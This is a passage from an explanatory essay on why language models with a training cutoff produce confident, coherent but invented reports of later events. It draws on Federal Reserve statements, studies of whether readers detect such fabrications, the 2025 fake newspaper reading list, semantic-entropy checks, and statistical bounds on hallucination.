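and the result depends on how strongly the slots are connected. With the five chances used above, it could be anything from zero to 50 per cent. It can't exceed 50 per cent, because the description of the economy is wrong in half of all drafts whatever happens to the other slots.

Connections between slots therefore tend to produce more drafts that are entirely right, but they also make errors occur in groups. Once a model has written that the committee lowered the rate, it tends to add details that usually accompany a cut, because it predicts the next words from text that now includes its own.

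The wording of real statements depends heavily on whether the committee lowered, raised or held the rate. In October 2025 it lowered the rate, citing greater risks to employment. In September 2026 it raised the rate and included a sentence saying the move would help bring inflation back to 2 per cent. In October 2026 it made no change, so it replaced that sentence with one about waiting for more information. The decision also limits the possible dissents, because a member can't dissent in favour of a quarter-point rise that the committee has just approved.

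Suppose a model with the 2025 cutoff guesses that the committee cut the rate in October 2026. It might then write that hiring had slowed, that the risks to employment had grown and that Miran had wanted a larger cut. In fact the committee left the rate alone and described the economy as strong, and two members wanted a rise. The draft would be wrong at nearly every point, but a reader looking for contradictions would find none, because the errors would support one another. Better knowledge of the genre makes the wrong statement more coherent. A less capable model might have explained the cut by the need to bring down inflation, which would have looked odd to a reader.

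An invented decision can also spread from one document to the next. Warsh opened the October press conference by repeating most of the statement almost word for word, as the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) shows. A model that had just invented a statement could do the same when asked for the chair's remarks, because the invented text would still be in its context window. The two documents would then agree only because the model had copied its own text.

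The rest of the remarks would be harder to invent correctly because they contain many more facts than the statement. For example, Warsh said that a revision had raised estimated growth in the first half of the year from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent, and that consumer spending had probably grown at a rate above 3 per cent in the third quarter. The official statement is close to the best case for a model with only genre knowledge, because much of its wording is fixed and there are few details to fill in.

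### The same sentence as forecast and as fabrication

Many people predict the outcomes of Fed meetings for a living. "The committee will keep the range at 3¾ to 4 per cent" is a forecast if the writer offers it as a judgment about something unknown, preferably with an indication of how likely it is. If a model has no information about the meeting and reports that the committee kept the range at 3¾ to 4 per cent, the sentence is a fabrication, even though it is true, because it presents a guess as a known fact.

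The Fed's records contain forecasts of this kind. Before the July meeting, according to the Federal Reserve, investors mainly expected no change in interest rates, but market prices implied about a one-in-three chance of a rise; the committee made no change. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that, before the September meeting, investors "placed high odds" on a quarter-point rise, and the committee did raise its target range.

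The July outcome did not make the one-in-three estimate wrong. Testing such estimates requires many of them. If they are well judged, about a third of the events given a one-in-three chance should happen. But a report before the July meeting that the committee had raised the rate would have been false. The committee's members also publish forecasts. In September they raised their median projection for 2026 inflation from 3.6 to 3.7 per cent, Xinhua reported. The earlier figure was not a fabrication, because it was labelled as a projection.

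A frozen model could in principle make the same kind of forecast. Suppose it gives a rise in July a probability of one in three, as the market did. If a user asks for a hundred news reports about the meeting, about 33 will announce a rise and the rest will announce no change. Together, the reports express a reasonable forecast. But most users ask for only one. Although that report comes from the same probabilities, it is a fabrication because it states one sampled outcome as fact, with no sign that the model's probabilities were divided.

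Pham and Cunningham (2024) used this in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future When It Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*. In mid-2023 they asked two versions of ChatGPT, whose training data stopped in September 2021, about events from 2022. Sometimes they asked for a prediction directly, and sometimes they asked for a story set later, in which a character looked back on the events. In one story, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech about the past year's inflation and unemployment. The researchers repeated each request many times and examined the distribution of answers.

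With GPT-4, the stories produced more accurate answers than direct questions, most clearly for the winners of the main Academy Awards. This is possibly because the model tended to refuse direct questions about the future or answer them very cautiously, which a request for fiction avoids. If so, the model's probabilities already favoured some outcomes, and the story format made them easier to draw out. The evidence is limited because it covers only a handful of awards in a single year, and it depends on the stated cutoff being accurate. However, when Pham and Cunningham repeated the tests in 2024, after the models' training data had come to cover the events, GPT-4's accuracy rose considerably, which suggests that it had mostly been guessing the first time.

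The researchers in these experiments had asked for fiction, knew that the model lacked the facts, and treated the collected answers as a forecast, so the invented speech by Powell was not a fabrication in the sense used here. If someone had copied one of the speeches into a news article as a record of what Powell said, that speech would have become a fabrication. This is easy to do by accident because the character in the story speaks about the events in the past tense and with complete confidence.

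*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) raises the same issue with an entire meeting. It uses language models to play the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, who set an interest rate in a simulated five-stage meeting. The researchers reported that the system projected the federal funds rate accurately and that the simulated members behaved much like the real ones. But for a meeting before the underlying model's cutoff, an accurate result could come partly from recall, so only meetings after the cutoff can show whether the simulation forecasts anything.

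A simulated meeting contains many more claims than the rate it is meant to forecast, because each simulated member takes a position and gives reasons under a real official's name. A user could reasonably present the final rate as a forecast, along with how often earlier simulations had been right. The invented arguments are harder to use this way. A simulation run before the October meeting might well have predicted the correct range, and some runs might even have had Cook vote for a rise, but the reasons given for her vote would still have been made up.

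## Why reading does not expose a fabricated report

A reader who doesn't know who won the election in Port Ellery can't compare a report of it with the result. They can only judge the report as a piece of writing and ask whether it fits what they already know. The argument that this will not expose a fabrication has four premises:

1. A reader who lacks the fact must go by form, coherence, detail and fit with prior knowledge.
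2. Training makes models good at producing text with exactly these qualities.
3. The cues that separate careful from careless human writing therefore do not separate true reports from ones that a model has invented.
4. Real events are often surprising, so the invented version may look more likely than the truth.

A reader who doesn't know the fact must, almost by definition, rely on something else. There is also good evidence that models can reproduce the form of a report, and a Fed statement with every variable detail wrong could still match most of the real wording. The claims about cues and surprise need more argument, and experiments with readers can test some of them.

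### Why detail is a good sign in human writing

Detail is useful evidence that a human writer was careful, because it takes work to get. A reporter who gives an exact vote share has usually looked it up, while someone repeating a rumour tends to be vague. If 90 per cent of careful reports give an exact share and only 30 per cent of careless ones do, an exact share triples the odds that a report is careful.

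A language model can write "54 per cent" as easily as "a narrow majority", even when it has no information about the vote. If 90 per cent of genuine reports and 90 per cent of invented ones give an exact share, the number does not help a reader tell them apart. The same applies to correct spelling, a sensible order of paragraphs and quotations with a name and job title.

Deliberate human falsehoods also often have a recognisable style. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of them false or misleading, in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30 per cent. A routine report on interest rates contains few such appeals, whether it is real or invented.

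### When the true report looks less likely

Hoaxes tend to be more surprising than the truth, so it makes sense to suspect surprising news. This rule can mislead readers of a frozen model's output, because the model fills in missing details with what usually happens, which can make its invented reports less surprising than the real news.

Markets estimated a one-in-three chance of a rate rise at the Fed's July 2026 meeting. If 300 meetings had those odds, about 200 real reports would announce no change and about 100 would announce a rise. If a model also fabricated one report for each meeting and always chose the most likely outcome, all 300 fabricated reports would announce no change. So 300 of the roughly 500 reports of no change (about 60 per cent) would be fabricated, while every report of a rise would be real. A reader who believed only reports of the expected outcome would accept all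 300 fabrications and reject about 100 true reports.

If the model instead announced a rise in a third of its reports, the outcome would not be evidence for or against a report being real. So the expected outcome is at best neutral evidence in this example. The October dissent is a real example of a surprising truth. A false report that Hammack and Kashkari had voted against the decision would probably have seemed more believable than the true report that Hammack and Cook had.

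### What people can tell by reading

Early experiments mostly tested whether readers could recognise machine-written text. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained a model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover could write an article to match a given headline, date and website name. Paid workers rated real news, propaganda by human authors, and Grover's version of each, with 100 articles of each kind and three raters per article. They rated Grover's ordinary news worse than real news, but when Grover rewrote the propaganda, the propaganda's average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the score mainly measured style, as Zellers and colleagues acknowledge.

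A year later, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), described a similar test. About 80 Americans per model read 25 real headlines, each followed by either the real article or one that the model had written, and guessed which it was. They were right 86 per cent of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model and 52 per cent of the time when they came from the largest GPT-3. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. With longer articles of about 500 words, accuracy for the largest GPT-3 was again 52 per cent.

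The paper mentions that factual errors can give an article away, because the model has no access to the particular facts behind a headline, but readers would need those facts to notice. The article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12 per cent of the answers about it were correct. It contained an error that anyone could have looked up. According to the article, a tenth of the members left in 1968 to found the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year to form the United Methodist Church.

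*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports similar figures. Evaluators correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a text 57.9 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with GPT-3. In the GPT-3 experiments, they guessed "human" two-thirds of the time, although the model wrote half the texts.

These results are limited because whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is true. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) therefore had participants use separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written a text and whether it was legitimate or fake. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on texts from six models, including GPT-4o and some much smaller ones. On a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human), each model's average authorship score was between 0.44 and 0.55, and the scores for human writing did not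 differ significantly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 98 per cent of the texts were machine-written, so perhaps 50 of the judgments concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The published counts are also hard to reconcile, because they imply about two judgments per person, while the paper gives a minimum of five. The researchers had also checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency to keep invented facts from affecting the result, so the study provides little evidence about whether readers can spot a fabrication.

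Wariness may not help either. Loth and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. But *Industrialized Deception* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that such people were more suspicious but only negligibly more accurate. It also found that people became 10.2 percentage points worse at spotting fakes when they judged texts for a long time.

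For *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela took ten real articles from South African news outlets and had GPT-4o rewrite each with false information about its main figure, keeping the tone and length. One original reported a police commissioner's accusations against senior colleagues. The false version added unnamed "government insiders" who suggested that the commissioner bore a grudge after missing a promotion. The 89 participants rated all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The false articles averaged 3.37 and the true ones 3.27.

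Local knowledge did not enable readers to tell false articles from true ones. When the published figures are converted back into ratings, the 56 South Africans rated false articles at about 3.5 and true ones at about 3.4, while the 33 participants from other countries rated them at about 3.2 and 2.9. Knowing the country seems to have made people more trusting of both kinds.

Participants also said what had influenced each judgment, which tests the claim about cues fairly directly. South Africans cited specific details for 19.4 per cent of their correct judgments and 17.4 per cent of their incorrect ones. Participants from elsewhere cited writing quality for 22.1 per cent of their correct judgments and 26.9 per cent of their incorrect ones. If these cues had helped, participants would have cited them much more often when they were right. Participants from elsewhere did cite logical coherence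 more often for correct judgments (20.0 per cent) than for incorrect ones (11.7 per cent), but South Africans did not (9.4 and 10.3 per cent).

The study is small, and most participants were under 25. Its fakes were edited versions of true articles, so they kept many accurate details that a model writing from nothing would have to invent. That probably made them harder to catch than a typical fabrication about events after a cutoff.

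People did much better, however, in a July 2026 experiment by Guo and colleagues, who showed 749 American adults a mix of true and false claims about real events, with the false ones written by GPT-4o. Participants given no special instructions rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one 76 per cent of the time. The events dated from after October 2023, so many participants may have heard of them, but they still rated true claims clearly higher on topics they called unfamiliar. On a seven-point scale, the gap was about 1.2 points for participants who leaned Republican and 2.0 for those who leaned Democratic.

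People who think they know little about a topic can sometimes separate true claims from false ones. They may know more than they realise, or notice that the false claims were written as misinformation. Neither would help much with a neutral report that names the wrong winner.

### The summer books that did not exist

In May 2025 two American newspapers carried "Heat Index", a summer supplement that recommended fifteen books. Only five of them were real, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The syndication company King Features supplied the supplement to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which published it on 15 May, and to the *Chicago Sun-Times*, where it was dated 18 May. The freelance writer responsible told Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had used ChatGPT to help find the books and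 had not checked its output.

All the authors were real, and the invented books suited them. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* quotes the description of an invented novel by Isabel Allende about a family facing rising seas and "long-buried secrets". The list also credited Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with "another science-driven thriller", about a conscious AI system. Someone who knew these authors' earlier work would have found nothing odd in either book.

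The errors look partly like the result of a training cutoff. None of the five real books was newer than 2012. Allende and Taylor Jenkins Reid both published novels in 2025, according to Canton Public Library's *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?*, but the list gave each of them an invented one instead. A cutoff can't explain every error, though, such as crediting Maggie O'Farrell with *Migrations*, a 2020 novel by Charlotte McConaghy. The press reports also don't establish which version of ChatGPT the writer used or whether it had searched the web.

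The list came to wide attention on 20 May. Futurism reported that a book podcaster had posted a picture of it and that the novelist Rachael King had passed it on to other book lovers. Min Jin Lee, one of the supposed authors, then wrote that she had not written a novel called *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing one. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) quotes her denial.

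Beres and Warzel then checked other pages of the supplement. One article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University, but a Cornell spokesperson told them that no such person worked there. Another quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. They found a real Mark Ellison in the area, who said he had never worked for the park service or spoken to the writer. These quotations had attracted much less attention than the books, perhaps because far more readers know what Isabel Allende has written than know who works at Cornell.

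According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, nobody at the company that owns the *Sun-Times* had reviewed the supplement, so its publication is not evidence that editors read the list closely and were fooled. But the people who exposed the errors either knew the books or asked someone who would know.

### Whether models read better than people

Language models are trained on far more news than any person could read, but an early test of how well one judged headlines was discouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 assessed 40 political headlines, half of them true. It correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, mainly because it seldom called any headline true. It recognised only 15 per cent of the true ones, called 20 per cent false and was unsure about the other 65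 per cent. If "unsure" counts as a wrong answer, its overall accuracy was 52 per cent.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a stricter score that avoids this problem. They paired each real news description with a negated version, as if "The council approved the plan" were paired with "The council did not approve the plan". The model judged each version true or false, and the pair counted only if both judgments were correct:

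strict accuracy = pairs with both versions judged correctly / all pairs

A model that calls everything true, or everything false, scores zero. Tossing a coin for each version would score 25 per cent. The researchers tested three small models from 2024 on 2,700 news items from 2016 to 2020 and 2,801 from after the models' cutoffs. The scores are percentages.

| Model and news period | True version judged true | False version judged false | Both correct |
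|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before cutoff | 74 | 46 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, after cutoff | 75 | 42 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before cutoff | 48 | 58 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after cutoff | 35 | 72 | 15 |
| Phi-3 mini, before cutoff | 14 | 97 | 12 |
| Phi-3 mini, after cutoff | 9 | 98 | 8 |

(For Llama 3.2 after the cutoff, the text of the paper gives 13 per cent instead of 15.)

Scores drop only four or five points after the cutoff, but they had little room to drop, because no model did noticeably better than chance even on the older news. Some of the decline may also come from the difference in subject matter, because the newer items were all political and the older ones came from general news.

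On news from after its cutoff, Llama 3 8B gave two contradictory versions of a story the same verdict in three-quarters of the pairs. It judged the true version correctly in 75 per cent of pairs but both versions correctly in only 21 per cent, so it must have called both true in 54 per cent. By the same subtraction, it called both false in another 21 per cent. It apparently judged whether the story sounded believable and paid little attention to what had happened in it. Phi-3 mini called both versions false about 90 per cent of the time, so it denied nearly all the real news.

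Alessa and colleagues also tried telling the models when their knowledge ended. With this warning, Llama 3 8B judged more items after its cutoff to be false, whether or not they were. It recognised 63 per cent of the false items instead of 42, but only 50 per cent of the true ones instead of 75, and its strict accuracy fell from 21 to 18 per cent. Asking for a confidence level with each answer raised Phi-3 mini's strict accuracy considerably, to 29 per cent, but did not help Llama 3 8B, which labelled at least 98 per cent of its answers as highly confident.

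Before their experiment with people, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, whose training data stopped in October 2023, on 40 true and 240 false claims about later events. The model answered as a range of simulated American adults and rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25, so it could partly tell them apart. The researchers also asked it separately what basis it had for judging each claim. Where it reported relevant general knowledge, the gap between true and false claims was 1.27 points. For the 108 false claims where it reported no reliable factual basis, the gap was 0.28.

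That smaller gap widened to 1.66 points when the model received a briefing on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, with a reminder that using such a tactic doesn't make a claim false. The model had learned nothing new about the events, so it must have been making better use of how the claims were written. The reminder mattered for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it received the briefing without the reminder, it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones, and its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44.

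These results are encouraging for spotting misinformation, because much of it relies on such tactics, but less so for spotting a plain, well-written report that gives the wrong interest rate. All the models in these tests are well behind the best current ones, which are probably better at detecting contradictions and suspicious wording. But even a better model that lacks the result of an election can't get it from a false report.

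### Stale names and missing surprises

Fabricated reports do have weaknesses that an alert reader can look for, such as outdated names. Many readers would notice if a report on the October 2026 Fed meeting still called Jerome Powell the chair, but only because they already know that Kevin Warsh replaced him. Someone whose knowledge is as old as the model's would see nothing wrong.

Another weakness of invented reports is their lack of surprises. Real reports contain details that nobody would have predicted, such as Cook and Hammack's joint dissent. A large collection of invented reports would probably contain too few of these, and a researcher might be able to detect the shortage. A lack of surprises in a single report is much weaker evidence, because plenty of real meetings are uneventful.

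Models can also invent odd details. In one of GPT-3's test articles, the actor Joaquin Phoenix wore a tuxedo to the Golden Globes with a paper bag over his head that read "I am a shape-shifter". Readers correctly identified this article as machine-written more often than any other, but still only 61 per cent of the time.

### Asking the same question again

A more promising idea is to ask the model several times. If it has the fact, its answers should agree, and if it is guessing, they should vary. The usual way to measure this variation is called semantic entropy. It takes four steps:

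1. Ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on and in a new conversation each time. Otherwise the model can simply copy its earlier answer from the context window.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Work out what share of the answers falls into each group. Call these shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
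4. Calculate the entropy of the shares in bits:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose we ask a model eight times who won the latest election in Port Ellery. It names Petra Holm four times, Ana Ruiz twice and two other people once each. Those shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give an entropy of 1.75 bits. The entropy would be zero if all eight answers named the same person.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents a model from looking uncertain when it has only varied its wording. For example, "Holm won" and "Victory went to Holm" are different strings of tokens but count as the same answer. A long report first has to be split into separate claims, with a question for each, because a model can be certain of the chair's name but guess the vote.

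This method works well for arbitrary guesses, but it fails when the model already gives one answer a much higher probability than the others. Suppose we ask a model with a June 2026 cutoff what range the Fed set in October, and repeat the question sixteen times. Its training data doesn't include the September rise, so it might well give the old range fifteen times, and the entropy would be only 0.34 bits. If we ask who dissented, it might name a different pair almost every time. The method would flag the incorrect dissenters but miss that the range is also wrong.

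If a model gives its most likely answer with probability p, the chance that it gives that answer in all of k runs is p to the power k. Over five runs, that is about 3 per cent when p is 0.5 and 77 per cent when p is 0.95, whether or not the answer is right. Stale answers are therefore likely to pass a check for consistency across runs. So are denials, since a model with no record of an election may say in eight runs out of eight that there wasn't one.

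High entropy doesn't prove an error either, because one of the varying answers may be correct, and some questions have several correct answers. Asking several different models is a slightly better test, but models trained on similar news up to a similar date will tend to share their outdated answers. A newspaper reader usually can't run the test, because they have one finished article and don't know which model wrote it or what the prompt was.

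### Which checks need an outside source

A reader can catch some errors from the text alone. A committee of twelve can't vote 10–3, and two candidates can't each win more than half the vote. A reader with access to the model can also expose many invented names and numbers by repeating the question, without any outside source. Both methods can only raise doubts, and a report that passes them may still be wrong about its main facts.

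Confirming a report requires checking each detail separately against a source that got its information from the event. A central bank's own statement can confirm an interest rate and the vote on it, and the official count can confirm an election result. The person quoted can confirm a quotation, an employer can confirm a job title, and a publisher can confirm that a book exists.

A second text helps only if its information comes from an independent source. The false reading list appeared in two newspapers, but both got it from King Features.

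Finding nothing is harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve publishes all its policy statements, so one that is missing from its website several days after the supposed meeting is almost certainly not real. Finding no report of a small town's mayoral election is much weaker evidence, since the local paper may have closed or may not put its stories online. Calling the town hall would be a better check.

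## Coverage gaps: why missing facts lead to invented ones

A coverage gap is the absence of a fact from everything a model can draw on, which means its weights and its context window. For example, a model that never saw the result of the Port Ellery election can't get the winner's name from either source. A reader who has only the model's report of the election is in much the same position, because they have no reliable text to get the name from.

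Suppose Petra Holm had won instead of Tomas Lind, and everything written about the result had changed to match. If the model would still give each possible answer the same probability, it has a coverage gap for the winner. A model with a June 2026 cutoff has such a gap for every event after June, unless someone gives it a text about that event. It can also have gaps for older events, either because its training text didn't cover them or because they left no lasting trace in the weights. Opinion polls from before the cutoff may improve the model's guess, but they don't close the gap, because its probabilities would be the same whether the polls turned out right or wrong.

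A coverage gap explains why a model can't reliably give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong answer instead of none. The best-known explanation for that is statistical.

### Estimating how much is missing

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied an ideal case in which the training text contains no errors, the world never changes and nobody prompts the model. They distinguished facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, from arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model that learns the rule can apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it can't work out what someone ate if it has not read about the lunch, and there are far more false statements about lunches than true ones.

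A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The Good-Turing method estimates a 20 per cent chance that the next statement from the same source will give the birthday of someone not covered by the 1,000.

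If we set aside one of the 1,000 statements at random and treat it as the next one, it will be new to the other 999 only if its birthday appears just once in the full set. The chance of that is 200 in 1,000. The number of facts that appear once therefore indicates how many facts are missing from the text.

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model's rate of false statements about arbitrary facts is at least this share minus a term for miscalibration and two usually small terms. A model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often, on average, in the text it learned from. A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for statements it has not seen, because new ones keep appearing. It can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones.

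### From writing to judging

Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors then generalised the argument to cover other errors, prompts and abstentions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They compared writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, and showed that a calibrated model that rarely wrote errors could also recognise them. So if a kind of error is impossible to recognise, a calibrated model must sometimes write it.

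The comparison starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. The training text contains only valid ones. Half the items in an imaginary test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. To use the language model as a judge, we look up the probability it gives to each item and take anything above 1/|E| as a verdict of "valid", where |E| is the number of errors in the set. For any model,

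err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts in the set, which is usually tiny compared with |E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts as valid and the total probability of those same texts in the source of the training data.

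The factor of 2 arises because half the test is valid texts and half is errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects also lead to errors, though less directly. If the model is calibrated, the texts it rejects have about the same total probability under the model as in the training source. But the model assigns each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can have a combined probability of no more than |V|/|E|, and errors must make up the rest of the total.

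Birthdays show how the bound works. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and generates statements by picking a person and one of 365 dates at random. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so it rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, which makes err_iiv equal to 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero, and

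err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 0.997

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 0.997. A model that has learned every country's capital can correctly classify every statement about capitals as true or false. Its err_iiv is therefore zero, and the bound permits an error rate of zero.

The argument also depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. If the total probability of the accepted texts were too high or too low, the model could improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities down or up together. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make such improvements until none is left.

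### What facts seen once reveal

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a version of the bound that uses the Good-Turing estimate. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list, and the training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes abstains. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of those examples whose question is answered only once in the training text. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), or the smallest such number if it varies between questions.

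If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This minimum is much lower when there is less data. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is only about 8 per cent with a million training examples, but 19 per cent with a billion. Capitals appear often, so the share that appear only once is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' observation that models rarely get a capital wrong.

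The theorem applies even to a model that has memorized every fact that appears only once in its training text. The errors concern people whose birthdays were not in that text, and the facts that appear once only help to estimate how many such people there are. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that has memorized every answer in its training text. For any other question, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate when N is large, so the bound can't be much improved.

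Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. If half the examples about birthdays were abstentions, this calibrated model would abstain half the time, whether or not it had learned the birthday in question.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often facts were repeated. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films and their casts. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about zero to about 50 per cent. That slope is half what the singleton rate alone would give, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned small language models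 on invented biographies. This is good evidence that missing facts drive errors under controlled conditions, though it doesn't provide an error rate for today's much larger models.

### Inventing without a gap

Book and article titles are hard for the theory to explain. Libraries, bookshops and authors' websites repeat them, so few should appear only once in training data, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model must store many other kinds of information in the same weights.

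*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* gives a mathematical version of this idea. It considers a model that has seen every true fact of some kind, such as every valid book number, but has too little memory to store the whole list exactly. The model must estimate how likely a given number is to be valid. With the usual logarithmic penalty for errors, the best use of its memory is to assign high confidence to every true fact and the same confidence to some false ones. The researchers found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers.

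A model may attribute a nonexistent novel to an author even though its training text covered that author's books thoroughly. More memory could fix that kind of error, but it would not supply the result of an election held after the model's cutoff.

### Why later events need a separate argument

Both versions of the theorem assume that training examples and later questions come from the same source. Kalai and Vempala say their model requires a world that doesn't change. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the training text contains dialogues with the same distribution of prompts that users will send, and add that error rates may be even higher when the distributions differ. Questions about events after the cutoff clearly violate the same-source assumption, because the training source contained no reports of those events.

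The singleton rate can therefore be badly misleading about later news. Suppose newspapers covered every election before June 2026 at least ten times and a model was trained on all the reports. No result would appear only once, so the singleton rate would be zero and the theorem would predict no errors. Yet the model would lack the result of every election after June. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, lists a mismatch between training text and prompts as a separate cause of errors.

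The theorem is more informative about events shortly before the cutoff. Kalai and Vempala mention that a very recent publication may appear only once in the training data because others have not yet had time to refer to it. The same is probably true of news from the last days before the cutoff.

One step of the proof does carry over to later events. Training can't depend on an answer that the training text doesn't contain, so the proof treats the answer as if it were picked after training finished. This is a convenient fiction for a birthday, but it is literally true of the Port Ellery election, since the town voted in October and the model's training text ended in June.

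### A derivation for events after the cutoff

The following derivation is not part of the *Nature* paper. It needs only elementary probability and does not assume that the model is calibrated.

Suppose an event has m equally likely outcomes and the model has no information about which one happened. It names an outcome with probability q and abstains with probability 1 − q. Whichever outcome it names, the chance that this is the right one is 1/m, because nothing in the model depends on what happened. So

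error rate = q × (1 − 1/m)

A model that guesses every time will be wrong half the time about an event with two equally likely outcomes. If it has to name the two dissenters on a committee of twelve, there are 66 equally likely pairs, and it will be wrong 98.5 per cent of the time. If it answers only one in twenty questions about the dissenters, it will give a wrong answer to about 5 per cent of them. The error rate therefore depends on both the number of possible outcomes and q, the share of questions the model answers.

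In a pretrained model that imitates news reports, q should be close to 1. Newspapers usually wait to report an election result until they know who won, so nearly every published report of a result names the winner and shows no sign that the reporter didn't know earlier. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about sentences that begin as if the writer knew the facts. Writers rarely end such sentences by admitting they have no idea, so a model that predicts text well will rarely end them that way either.

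The calibrated model in the proof has the same error rate on a question whose answer it never saw, if q is the share of training examples on that question that give an answer. Events after the training cutoff have no such examples, so the model has to follow the pattern in examples about earlier events, which in news is to state the outcome.

Post-training can lower q a great deal. Pęzik and colleagues told models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On questions about events after the last sharp drop in each model's knowledge, a 2024 version of GPT-4o declined 99 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent. The open model gpt-oss-120b declined only 32 per cent of the time, and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13 per cent. The results for these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, show that q can range from about 0.01 to 0.87 when the facts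 are missing in every case.

The answers the models did give were mostly wrong, as the formula predicts for questions with many possible answers. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.14 out of 2 for agreement with the correct answers in that period. If its refusals scored zero, its average without them was about 0.16. This is weak evidence that missing facts caused the errors, because the model scored only 0.36 on earlier events.

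### When some outcomes are likelier

Outcomes are rarely equally likely. Suppose that a central bank has a 0.78 chance of leaving its interest rate unchanged, a 0.11 chance of raising it and a 0.11 chance of cutting it, and that the model's probabilities are the same. If the model always answers and samples from these probabilities, it names each outcome with probability π and is then right with the same probability π. Its chance of being right is the sum of the squares, so

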